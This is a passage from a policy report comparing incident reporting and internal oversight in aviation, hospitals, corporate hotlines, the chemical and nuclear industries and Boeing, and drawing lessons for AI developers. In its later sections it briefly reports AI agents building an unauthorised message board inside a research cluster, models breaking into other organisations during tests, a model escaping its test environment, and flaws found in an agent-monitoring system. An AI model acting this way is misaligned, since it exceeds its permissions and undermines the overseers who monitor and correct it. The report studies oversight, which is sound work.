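Each party has reason to distrust the other two, and requiring them to agree gives each some protection. The airline can't quietly close a report that embarrasses it, because the FAA's representative has seen it. The union can object if the airline uses a confession as an excuse to get rid of someone. Months later, the committee can still ask the pilot what happened, which NASA can't do once it has returned the strip.

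The committee still cannot force the airline to change a checklist. Its recommendation has weight because the FAA helped write it and can use other powers if the airline refuses. The arrangement also requires a regulator to cooperate closely with the companies it regulates. Wei and Heim warn that a similar relationship in AI could lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the industry's interests.

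How well a reporting system works depends heavily on the industry. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the aviation model, including having NASA process the reports, but only 23 of about 800 US railroads joined, and some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. One reason for the difference may be that the FAA involved airlines and workers early in designing its system.

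### What hospitals missed and what they changed

A hospital can act on the incident reports it receives because it employs most of the people involved, controls the equipment and can change its procedures without asking a regulator. If the main weakness of internal reporting were a lack of power to order fixes, hospital reporting systems should work quite well.

In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of whether hospitals' incident reporting systems capture harm to patients. Reviewers had used medical records to identify harm to Medicare patients discharged in October 2008, and the inspector general's staff asked the hospitals whether their systems had picked up those events. The systems had captured an estimated 14 per cent of them. Of the 40 reported events in the sample, hospitals investigated 28 and changed a policy or practice after 5.

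On these figures, very roughly one in 60 harmful events led to a change through the reporting system. This ratio somewhat overstates the failure, because hospitals can learn about harm in other ways and many individual complications don't call for a new policy. But the hospitals had the authority to make changes and rarely made them in response to a report.

Hospital administrators said staff hadn't perceived about 62 per cent of all the events as reportable. Another quarter were events that staff normally reported but hadn't on that occasion. Fear of punishment wasn't the main explanation the hospitals gave. An immunity rule can't do much to encourage a report from a nurse who thinks a bad reaction to a drug is simply part of the treatment. The responders at OpenAI who advised letting the ExploitGym test continue made a somewhat similar judgement.

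Fear does affect whether some staff report incidents. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports in court. The true effect could be smaller, because the survey measured what physicians expected to do and they have an interest in legal protection.

Later research is only slightly more encouraging. In 2015, Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies of hospital incident reporting and found some evidence that hospitals changed their settings or processes after reports, but little evidence that patients did better as a result or that managers addressed the deeper causes of errors. They also found no strong evidence that incident reporting outperformed other ways of finding errors, such as reviewing records.

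Reporting is still useful because staff can describe a near miss that leaves no trace in a patient's record. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Hospitals therefore get many chances to fix a fault before anyone is badly hurt. To use those chances, they also need someone with the time and authority to read the reports and make changes.

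### Testing whether company hotlines answer

Companies run hotlines for a wider range of problems, including fraud, harassment and bribery. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested these hotlines by submitting reports himself. About a fifth of the companies had some obstacle to reporting, and about a tenth didn't respond in time.

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), the earlier draft, describes the design in detail. Soltes drew a random sample of 250 companies from 685 large and medium-sized US firms. Over two months, nearly all of them received four scenarios, through a website or by email, about bribery, delayed invoices, harassment and discrimination. Each scenario ended with a request for guidance, because a company can investigate an ordinary complaint without telling the reporter what it did. Soltes checked for an answer after two weeks.

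Some obstacles would have stopped a report entirely. Links led to the wrong page, phone lines were dead, and emails bounced. One supposedly anonymous hotline accepted emails only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, the woman who answered the phone told the caller he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offered to take his report anonymously.

The 13 per cent of companies in the sample that discouraged anonymity tended to have more recent violations and a higher predicted risk of weak financial controls. These companies probably had the most to learn from employees who were afraid to give their names, though they may have had good reasons to discourage anonymity, since investigators can work faster when they know whom to ask.

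More than 90 per cent of companies replied, which is evidence against the view that hotlines exist only to protect companies in court. The replies were less reassuring, because companies disagreed about the same scenarios. In the bribery scenario, a city council member who could influence later decisions about the company's property wanted to use its car park for his child's school. Most companies asked for more details, and the 46 that answered immediately were split about evenly between yes and no. In the scenario about delayed invoices, some companies thought the delay might be fraud, while others saw it as ordinary cash management.

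Soltes did not continue the exchanges, so his results show whether companies answer reports but very little about whether they stop misconduct. He stresses that a company can have a working hotline and still fail to investigate reports properly. The security company ADT used to receive more than 100 allegations of fraud a year on its hotline, but nobody adequately investigated the usable ones until 2014. Over two years, more than seven calls pointed to the same theft. ADT lost over $100,000, and its audit manager estimated that a proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000.

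A joint report by an organisation of security executives and a hotline vendor is more favourable. It covered nearly 200,000 reports at 500 organisations over four years, and 46 per cent led to some kind of action, according to the business publication CFO. The vendor had an interest in showing that hotlines work, and "some kind of action" could range from a dismissal to a reminder about the rules.

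### Why busy hotlines go with fewer lawsuits

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, examined nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. They found that companies with more reports went on to face fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and to pay smaller amounts. The data came from Navex, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Navex also runs Anthropic's noncompliance hotline.

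*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives effect sizes from an earlier draft of the two researchers' paper, based on more than 900 companies. Companies that used their internal reporting systems one standard deviation more than others, roughly the gap between an average user and a clearly heavy one, had 3.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits the next year and paid 8.9 per cent less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9 and 20.4 per cent.

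This is a correlation because nobody assigned companies busy or quiet hotlines. Managers who listen to their staff may encourage reports and also treat people well enough to avoid lawsuits. Stubben and Welch found that companies that used their reporting systems heavily were older and more profitable, and that companies with weak governance used theirs less. Statistical controls can adjust for profits and age much more easily than for whether managers listen. If a badly run company only advertised its hotline more, it might not face any fewer lawsuits.

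Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits. Companies with more misconduct should have more of both, so the volume of reports doesn't seem to be merely a measure of how much is going wrong. They also didn't find that companies with busier hotlines had more reports made to regulators. The results fit their theory that managers use hotline reports to deal with problems early.

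However, fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean less harm. A company that hears about a problem early can fix it, or it can settle quietly with the one person likely to sue. The number of lawsuits is an even weaker measure for AI safety, because the people a dangerous model might hurt often don't know that anything has happened and so can't sue.

### Whether people stop reporting when nothing follows

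A hotline may receive few reports because employees have given up on it. Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*, cite earlier research in which many employees kept quiet about wrongdoing because they believed their organisation could not or would not act. They also cite surveys by the accounting firm Ernst & Young, in which only 35 to 45 per cent of employees worldwide thought their company had ever penalised anyone for breaking its standards of conduct.

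Krügel and Uhl ran a laboratory experiment to test the effect of weak penalties. They put participants in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, each participant chose between a safe option worth 100 points and a risky one worth 150. Each risky choice added a 0.3 per cent chance that the whole group would lose everything at the end. If all three took the risk every time, the chance of losing everything was about 9 per cent. The risky option stood for misconduct that benefits one employee and could ruin the company.

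In one version, participants could give up 10 points to anonymously report a colleague who had taken the risk. A reported colleague had a 50 per cent chance of losing the 50-point bonus. Even a risk-taker who was sure to be reported would therefore earn 125 points on average, more than an honest colleague.

In Krügel and Uhl's experiment, almost nobody reported anyone when the reporting system lacked effective punishment. Participants also took the risk more often than in groups with no way to report, and the behaviour spread quickly from one person to another. When punishment was severe and certain, people did report, and misconduct fell substantially. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a reporting system without effective punishment may weaken people's own motivation to behave well, perhaps because it signals that the organisation doesn't take the rule seriously.

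The experiment's payoffs partly explain the silence. A single risky choice cost each colleague at most about 4.5 points on average, less than half of what it cost to report it. Reporting made sense mainly if it would deter further risks or if a participant cared about the rule for its own sake. Participants could earn at most 15 euros, whereas an AI researcher who believes that a disabled safeguard could get people killed has a far stronger reason to speak up, even if she doubts that the company will punish anyone.

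The experiment and the aviation model are compatible because they concern different kinds of reports, although one seems to support punishment and the other leniency. Pilots mostly tell NASA about events they took part in, and the FAA waives penalties only for honest mistakes. Krügel and Uhl studied people who report a colleague's deliberate choice. A company could forgive an engineer who admits to misconfiguring a filter and still dismiss a manager who knowingly ordered the filter turned off.

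### What AI companies could copy

The waiver for honest mistakes is the easiest part of the aviation system to adopt. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to retaliate against people for making a report, but that promise may not cover the reporter's own part in the fault. A company could add such a waiver immediately, with conditions like the FAA's. It would have protected Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, from a penalty for opening an executive's email if, as she says, she did so by accident.

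Removing names from reports would protect people much less well at AI developers than in aviation. Thousands of crews might misread the same runway sign, so a report without names doesn't reveal who the pilot was. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and an unusual incident might identify the company, the project and perhaps the few people who knew about it. Even if NASA deleted every name from an account of AI agents building a message board inside a research cluster, many people in the industry might still guess where it happened.

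Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model suits AI for several other reasons. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share the model details that others would need to learn from an incident. AI workers have almost no unions that could sit on a joint committee. Harms from general-purpose models also cross many industries, while aviation incidents stay within one. Some of the information is dangerous to share, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the escape.

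The most important thing missing from AI incident reporting is a regulator with the power to act on the reports. The California office that receives them cannot order a repair, and neither can NASA. The European Commission's powers are closer to the FAA's, but mainly for models on sale in the EU. A reporting system like NASA's, without a regulator like the FAA, would collect warnings and leave developers to decide what to do about them.

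Some evidence suggests that reports have more effect when they go to someone who can punish. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by about 10 per cent on average. The threat of enforcement may have pushed companies to protect data better. But companies also looked for gaps in the rules, and where a state exempted encrypted data, they did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13 per cent.

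SB 53 has a similar weakness because its narrow definition of a critical safety incident excludes most near misses. A voluntary system could collect those, and Wei and Heim report a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. The agents' first unauthorised message board was such a near miss for OpenAI. With a description of it in June, staff at another developer could have checked their own tests, much as TWA's pilots could have used United's warning.

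Soltes proposed that law enforcement agencies test a company's hotline by calling it before giving the company credit for having one. His method would need almost no changes for use at an AI developer. With the company's agreement, an outside assessor could have an employee report a realistic but harmless fault, such as a disabled monitor on an unused model. The assessor could record how long the report took to reach someone who could order a repair, and whether that person ordered one.

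## Industry self-policing with and without sanctions: chemicals, nuclear power and Boeing

Companies that share a reputation have a reason to police one another, because an accident at one can bring regulation and public anger on all of them. The US nuclear industry set up a body for this in 1979, and the US chemical industry started a programme in 1989. Both relied mainly on peer pressure, but nuclear operators also faced a regulator that could shut down a reactor. An industry body sits outside each company, but the companies it checks also run and fund it, so it has trouble acting against them, much as a board committee or responsible officer does inside a company. Boeing's arrangement is closer to an internal oversight body, since some of its employees certify its aircraft on behalf of the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

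### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 per cent of the US public had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30 per cent in 1980, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade group, responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, an environmental, health and safety programme that every member had to adopt.

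The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code called for an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a company could achieve by redesigning a production line or using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

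King and Lenox tested two opposing predictions. Many economists expected a code without penalties to fail, because a company could join for the better reputation and skip the expensive work. Membership might even help conceal its poor performance by making it harder for outsiders to tell clean companies from dirty ones. Other scholars thought companies would improve without formal penalties if their chief executives had to face their peers and could learn from them.

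King and Lenox tested these competing views using the toxic emissions reports that US factories file with the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from its size and line of business. The sample included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They compared these members with the chemical companies outside the programme.

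Members of the programme did not improve faster than non-members, and in one statistical model they improved more slowly. A second model, which controlled for lasting differences between companies, found no significant effect, but few companies joined or left during the period, so it had little data for detecting one. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at roughly the same pace. The programme is therefore hard to credit for the fall, unless it worked mainly by drawing attention to the companies that had stayed out.

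King and Lenox also found that heavier polluters were more likely to be members, as the economists' theory predicted. They acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, making them look dirtier at the start. A defender of the programme responded in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the association had since introduced a modern management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. Those changes came too late to affect the data.

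### Fewer accidents but more pollution

King and Lenox could not fully separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins. A company may join because it finds pollution hard to cut and wants help, in which case the programme did not cause its slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that would not directly change pollution at a particular plant. For example, if local pressure in New Jersey made Dow Chemical more willing to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana would enter the programme too, although nothing in Louisiana had changed.

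Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that members' plants raised their pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in general were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference equals roughly four years of progress. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered fewer plants and mainly found that members did not reduce pollution for a given size of plant. Only some versions of its model showed an increase, of 7 to 9 per cent. Neither the draft nor the published paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

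The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3 per cent, or 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants. The study counted accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

That estimate needs caution. The presentation slides for Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimated reduction is relative to the 4.31 accidents that the model predicts members' plants would have had outside the programme. Members may well run more dangerous plants, but it would be surprising if their accident rate without the programme were nearly four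 times that of other companies. The result is also statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. Matching similar plants with each other instead gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or very roughly 30 per cent. The programme probably prevented some accidents, but this smaller figure is easier to believe.

Both results can hold because a company bears much more of the cost of an accident than of its pollution. An explosion damages its plant, injures its staff and raises its insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some accidents fairly cheaply by being more attentive, and workers have good reason to cooperate. To cut pollution, a company often has to redesign a process or buy equipment, and it may get nothing back, especially if no law limits the chemical in question. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point out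 that the programme made chief executives sign yearly reports and answer to one another at regional meetings. An executive under that pressure could make safety improvements profitably, but would lose money by reducing emissions.

Pressure among members therefore seems to have worked without penalties where it pushed companies to do what was already in their interest. Even there, it wasn't the only pressure, since workplace safety law and the risk of lawsuits applied to members and non-members alike. An AI developer has a similar interest in protecting its model weights from theft, but a weaker one in preventing its tests from harming other companies.

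After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a national commission recommended that the US drilling industry set up a self-regulation programme modelled on Responsible Care, although nobody had yet tested Responsible Care's effect on accidents. The commission also described a survey of crews at Transocean, the rig's owner, from the weeks before the blowout. About 46 per cent of respondents felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The company's managers would not have learned about those situations through a code of conduct unless it also dealt with that fear.

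Critics of the early programme had wanted outside checks, and from 2005 the association made third-party certification mandatory. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it gives little support to the idea that outside audits alone change behaviour.

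### When companies keep promises to police themselves

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied what makes companies keep promises to regulate themselves, using a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

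One finding favours a strict regulator and the other a lenient one, but they are compatible because they concern different moments, when a company makes a promise and when it has to keep it. A company that volunteers is more likely to mean its promise than one that only wants to escape a penalty, which may lose interest once it has escaped. Regular inspections then make it harder for the company that volunteered to neglect its promise. The second finding may partly reflect which companies regulators threaten, because Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to keep their promises.

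OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their first safety policies before any law required them, which on this evidence counts in their favour. But no US regulator routinely inspects their training runs the way an air-quality inspector can visit a factory. A voluntary promise without inspections had only one of the two advantages Short and Toffel identified. They conclude that self-regulation cannot replace traditional enforcement.

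### How nuclear operators press one another

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees described how it works in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the risk that another serious accident at any plant would turn the public against all the companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses the plants and can order them to stop operating.

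The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other operators, to watch people at work for about two weeks. The team reports its findings to the company in confidence, and INPO grades the plant. Chief executives see one another's grades at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues whose businesses are endangered by that plant. A poor grade can also raise a company's insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer considers grades when setting them. If a chief executive still doesn't respond, INPO can go to the company's board.

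The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine a company or close a plant, but it can report its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). King and Lenox write that INPO had done this twice, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which INPO could rely on if persuasion failed. They add that INPO had fewer members than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's program, and that government regulation limited competition among them. No such regulation limits competition among AI developers, so a delay at one developer hurts it and helps its rivals more than it would in nuclear power.

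### Peach Bottom

Early letters from INPO and the NRC, and an NRC fine, did not solve the problem at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two working reactors. INPO criticised the plant in December 1985 and then wrote to the chairman of its operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The company later said that it had seemed to be making progress in the spring of 1986. In June 1986, the NRC fined the company $200,000 for violations that resulted from repeated errors by operators. It found a "generally complacent attitude" among the operations staff, and a senior official wrote to the chairman to emphasise this.

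In March 1987 the NRC received information that operators at a Philadelphia Electric Company nuclear plant had slept in the control room area and left it unattended. The agency confirmed this in the first stage of an investigation, and on 31 March it ordered the company to shut down both reactors (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). The NRC's chairman later blamed both the operators' "pervasive inattentiveness" and the company's failure to correct it. Under the order, the company could not restart either reactor until it had submitted a detailed plan for running the plant safely.

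Nine months later the company's top executives were still in their jobs. On 11 January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, bypassed them and wrote to a special committee of the company's board. He strongly criticised the management and its revised reorganisation plan, and INPO asked for the letter to be made public. The Philadelphia Electric Company sent the letter to the NRC on 29 January, claiming that it raised "no new substantive issues". But the company also admitted that its earlier efforts had not corrected the root causes of the operators' behaviour, and its senior managers accepted full responsibility.

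Three Mile Island Alert records that the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company resigned on 3 February. J. Lee Everett, still chairman and chief executive, signed the open letter to employees in the company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* that month. By August Joseph Paquette was chief executive, and an official of the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) wrote to ask him about the company's contacts with the NRC.

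INPO may deserve most of the credit for the president's departure. The president left 23 days after Pate's letter, whereas the shutdown order had not removed the company's leaders in nine months. Pate wrote to the directors, who could dismiss executives, and criticised the managers above the operators who had fallen asleep. INPO could also rely on its own inspectors' findings, whereas OpenAI's directors in 2023 depended partly on a source they felt unable to name.

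But INPO had written to the chairman while the reactors were still running, and he stayed. By January 1988 the company had two idle reactors and needed the NRC's permission to restart them. The NRC cited INPO's report alongside its own inspection reports when it described the problems the company was addressing, so a board that ignored INPO would have risked a longer shutdown. The order of events can't prove why each executive left, but industry pressure had failed before the shutdown, and the shutdown made that pressure much harder to resist.

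In 1988 the NRC fined individual reactor operators for the first time and imposed a civil penalty on the company. The NRC confirmed in a letter to a state official that the company's penalty was the largest ever for a utility. Operators and executives thus both faced consequences for the same failure, although different bodies imposed them.

The NRC intervened more directly in a company's internal reporting system at Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut. Employees had complained that the company neglected safety concerns and retaliated against people who raised them. The plant already had a programme for handling employees' concerns, but staff had little reason to trust it. In October 1996, while all three reactors were shut down, the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for handling such concerns and to hire an independent third party, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan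 until the company could show that its programme worked. The NRC could insist on the overseer because the company needed the NRC's consent to restart the reactors.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every detail of every aircraft, so US law lets it delegate part of the work to manufacturers. At Boeing, roughly 1,000 employees belong to a unit that can determine on the FAA's behalf whether a design or an aircraft meets the safety rules. The FAA oversees the unit, but Boeing pays its members and controls their careers. A member's signature has legal force, unlike that of any AI developer's Safety Advisory Group or responsible officer. But withholding it may delay a delivery that Boeing badly wants to make.

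In August 2020 the FAA proposed penalties of $1.25 million against Boeing, alleging that the company had compromised the independence of its certification unit. The FAA said managers at Boeing's South Carolina factory had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with their work, and that some members reported to managers outside the unit. Later that year, after two 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture and its certification unit.

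The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit's management had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through members' salaries and the rankings that determine whom Boeing furloughs first. An AI company that protected its Responsible Scaling Officer only against dismissal would leave a similar gap, because a chief executive who controls the officer's pay, including any equity, could use it to punish the officer.

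The experts also found that Boeing's safety procedures were complex and kept changing, which confused employees. They saw a disconnect on safety culture between senior management and the rest of the company, and they questioned whether the reporting systems ensured that employees could speak openly without retaliation. Boeing had several channels for reporting concerns by then, but an employee could still not know which one to use or whether it was safe.

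On 5 January 2024, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA was already responding to this failure when the expert panel reported. The agency limited production of the 737 MAX to 38 aircraft a month, and in late February it gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems that took account of the panel's findings.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed another $3.1 million in penalties for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee outside the certification unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the member had found did not comply with standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. If the allegation is true, the reorganisation had not ended the pressure that the FAA objected to in 2020, but it also suggests that the member was willing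 to make an unwelcome finding.

The unit's members had legal authority and, after the reorganisation, more distance from production managers. Even so, Boeing faced its most serious consequences when the FAA withheld things the company needed. The penalties proposed in 2025 equalled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. The production limit cost Boeing far more, because airlines pay much of an aircraft's price on delivery. The FAA did not raise the limit until October 2025, when it allowed 42 aircraft a month.

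The FAA also took back some of the work it had delegated when it stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In late September 2025 it returned part of this work, and Boeing and the FAA began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. This let the FAA compare Boeing's decisions with those of its own inspectors, and it could withdraw the permission again without first winning a lawsuit.

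## Proposals to give internal bodies binding power

Boeing's certification staff could refuse to sign off on an aircraft, but the company still controlled their pay. Researchers and companies have proposed ways to give safety bodies at AI developers more protection, more authority or better information. Nearly all of these proposals need the consent of the executives or directors they would constrain.

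### Safety staff whom the chief executive cannot dismiss

Caputo used his comparison with independent agencies to propose changes below board level. He wants OpenAI to protect members of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), and of the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, against dismissal. The board would have to ratify their appointments, and they would report directly to it. Their money would come from a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth.

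This proposal would help where the engineer's report of a switched-off monitor stalled, because a SAG chair protected from dismissal could safely tell the directors about it. The directors would be better informed, but they, not the staff, would still decide whether to delay the release.

OpenAI's board could probably adopt most of these changes itself. The value of protection against dismissal would still depend on which grounds for dismissal the rules allow. OpenAI said it dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang for mishandling sensitive information, which most employers would treat as sufficient cause. Protection would have helped them only if someone outside management, such as the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), had to examine the evidence first. Even a protected researcher who owns shares would still lose money if a delay let a competitor get ahead.

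Caputo acknowledges that protected teams would slow decisions and take up resources that could go towards beneficial uses of AI. US courts have turned against independent agencies on similar grounds since *Seila Law v. CFPB*, a 2020 case in which the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the head of a consumer protection agency at will. Caputo replies that the executive branch still serves the public, whereas a company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the public good. A chief executive also doesn't answer to voters, so the main democratic argument for letting a president dismiss officials at will doesn't apply to companies.

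### An ethics board with a veto

Schuett and colleagues examined how a company could design an ethics board, a group separate from its directors that promotes ethical behaviour. The board could review releases, interpret the company's principles or receive reports from whistleblowers. In one example, an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. An ethics board could take the case to the directors and advise the engineer on legal help. The engineer could also show the board sensitive material with less risk of a leak, because the board would be part of the company or under contract to it. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI might have benefited from such a board.

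An ethics board usually can't force the directors to do anything, so Schuett and colleagues treat whether its decisions should be binding as a main design choice. A board with binding power could veto or delay a release instead of only recommending a delay. The company could also set up the board as a separate legal entity and define its powers in a contract. Management would have to sign the contract, and the directors would have to give up some of their control over releases.

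Giving an internal body a veto over releases would change little at OpenAI, where the SSC can already halt a release, but more at a company where executives alone decide. Such a veto would not have covered the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations, because those tests did not involve a release. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the ethics board to do it, which would be especially harmful if the board had time only for a quick check.

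### Auditors who report to the directors

An internal audit function would help with investigation. Schuett and colleagues write that risk management at AI companies seems less advanced than in aviation, and that weaknesses will probably go unnoticed unless someone deliberately looks for them. Internal auditors usually do this work. They could report to the board's risk committee and to a chief risk officer.

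An auditor who listed every route into Anthropic's models and sent a test question through each would probably have quickly found the eleven-month gap in the company's bioweapon filters. No employee would have needed to notice the gap and decide to report it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer would not have controlled the inquiry.

Audit is the easiest of these proposals for management to accept because executives would keep their power over releases. The directors could set it up and choose who runs it, but they may do nothing about the findings. Audit is also too slow for some incidents. The responders who saw the ExploitGym alert on 27 June needed a rule they could apply that day, and an audit report would have come at the end of the quarter.

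### Outside evaluators inside the company

An evaluator from another organisation doesn't depend on the developer for a salary or promotion. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to its internal systems. They have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, the company compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Other evaluators get less access. The biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, for instance, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them.

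OpenAI had already tried a smaller arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This test was separate from their six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In November, OpenAI agreed terms with four assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

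| | METR at Anthropic | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Two | Six |
| Length | No end date in press accounts | Three weeks | Four months |
| What they may see | Internal tools and systems, but not certain details of model architecture | Internal code and documentation | Code, data and models relevant to agreed claims |
| Whom they may talk to | Staff, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Some technical staff | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names |
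| What the company may remove from publications | Customer data, legally privileged material, some architecture details | Sensitive information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Whether they may discuss redactions | Yes, including whether they were justified | Not independently | Yes, including how they affect the conclusions |

According to The Wall Street Journal, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share from the pilot evaluation. OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. Because the two groups couldn't independently disclose what was redacted, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed a trade secret or an embarrassing weakness. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified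 this. The pilot was therefore useful to OpenAI but gave the public little information. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

METR can publish its reviews of Anthropic without prior approval and publicly criticise redactions, which gives the company a reason to redact sparingly. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November, although the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require an outside review. METR can make inaction harder to hide, but it cannot order a repair or stop a training run.

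The terms of OpenAI's November agreements help explain why Zvi thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but a broader assessment of monitoring must wait until its scope is agreed. Transluce has six weeks to examine alignment tests and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. An employee who reports noncompliance would need someone to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and Zvi points out that none of the four will primarily do this.

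Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the research teams' members. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo's published terms support much of the criticism. However, the terms bar OpenAI from withholding data or requesting redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Companies have some good reasons to limit what evaluators can see and publish. They worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Architecture details are the hardest to decide on, because a leaked design could help a competitor, but the design may also determine whether anyone can read the model's reasoning. Balesni had been warning OpenAI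 about that risk. An evaluator who can't see or publish the relevant details may be unable to explain why a monitor will stop working.

Six people also can't read everything a large developer produces. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs made this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks get whole teams of examiners. Anthropic could also decline to renew METR's access, which a bank cannot do to its examiners because they have a regulator's backing.

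### The White House accord

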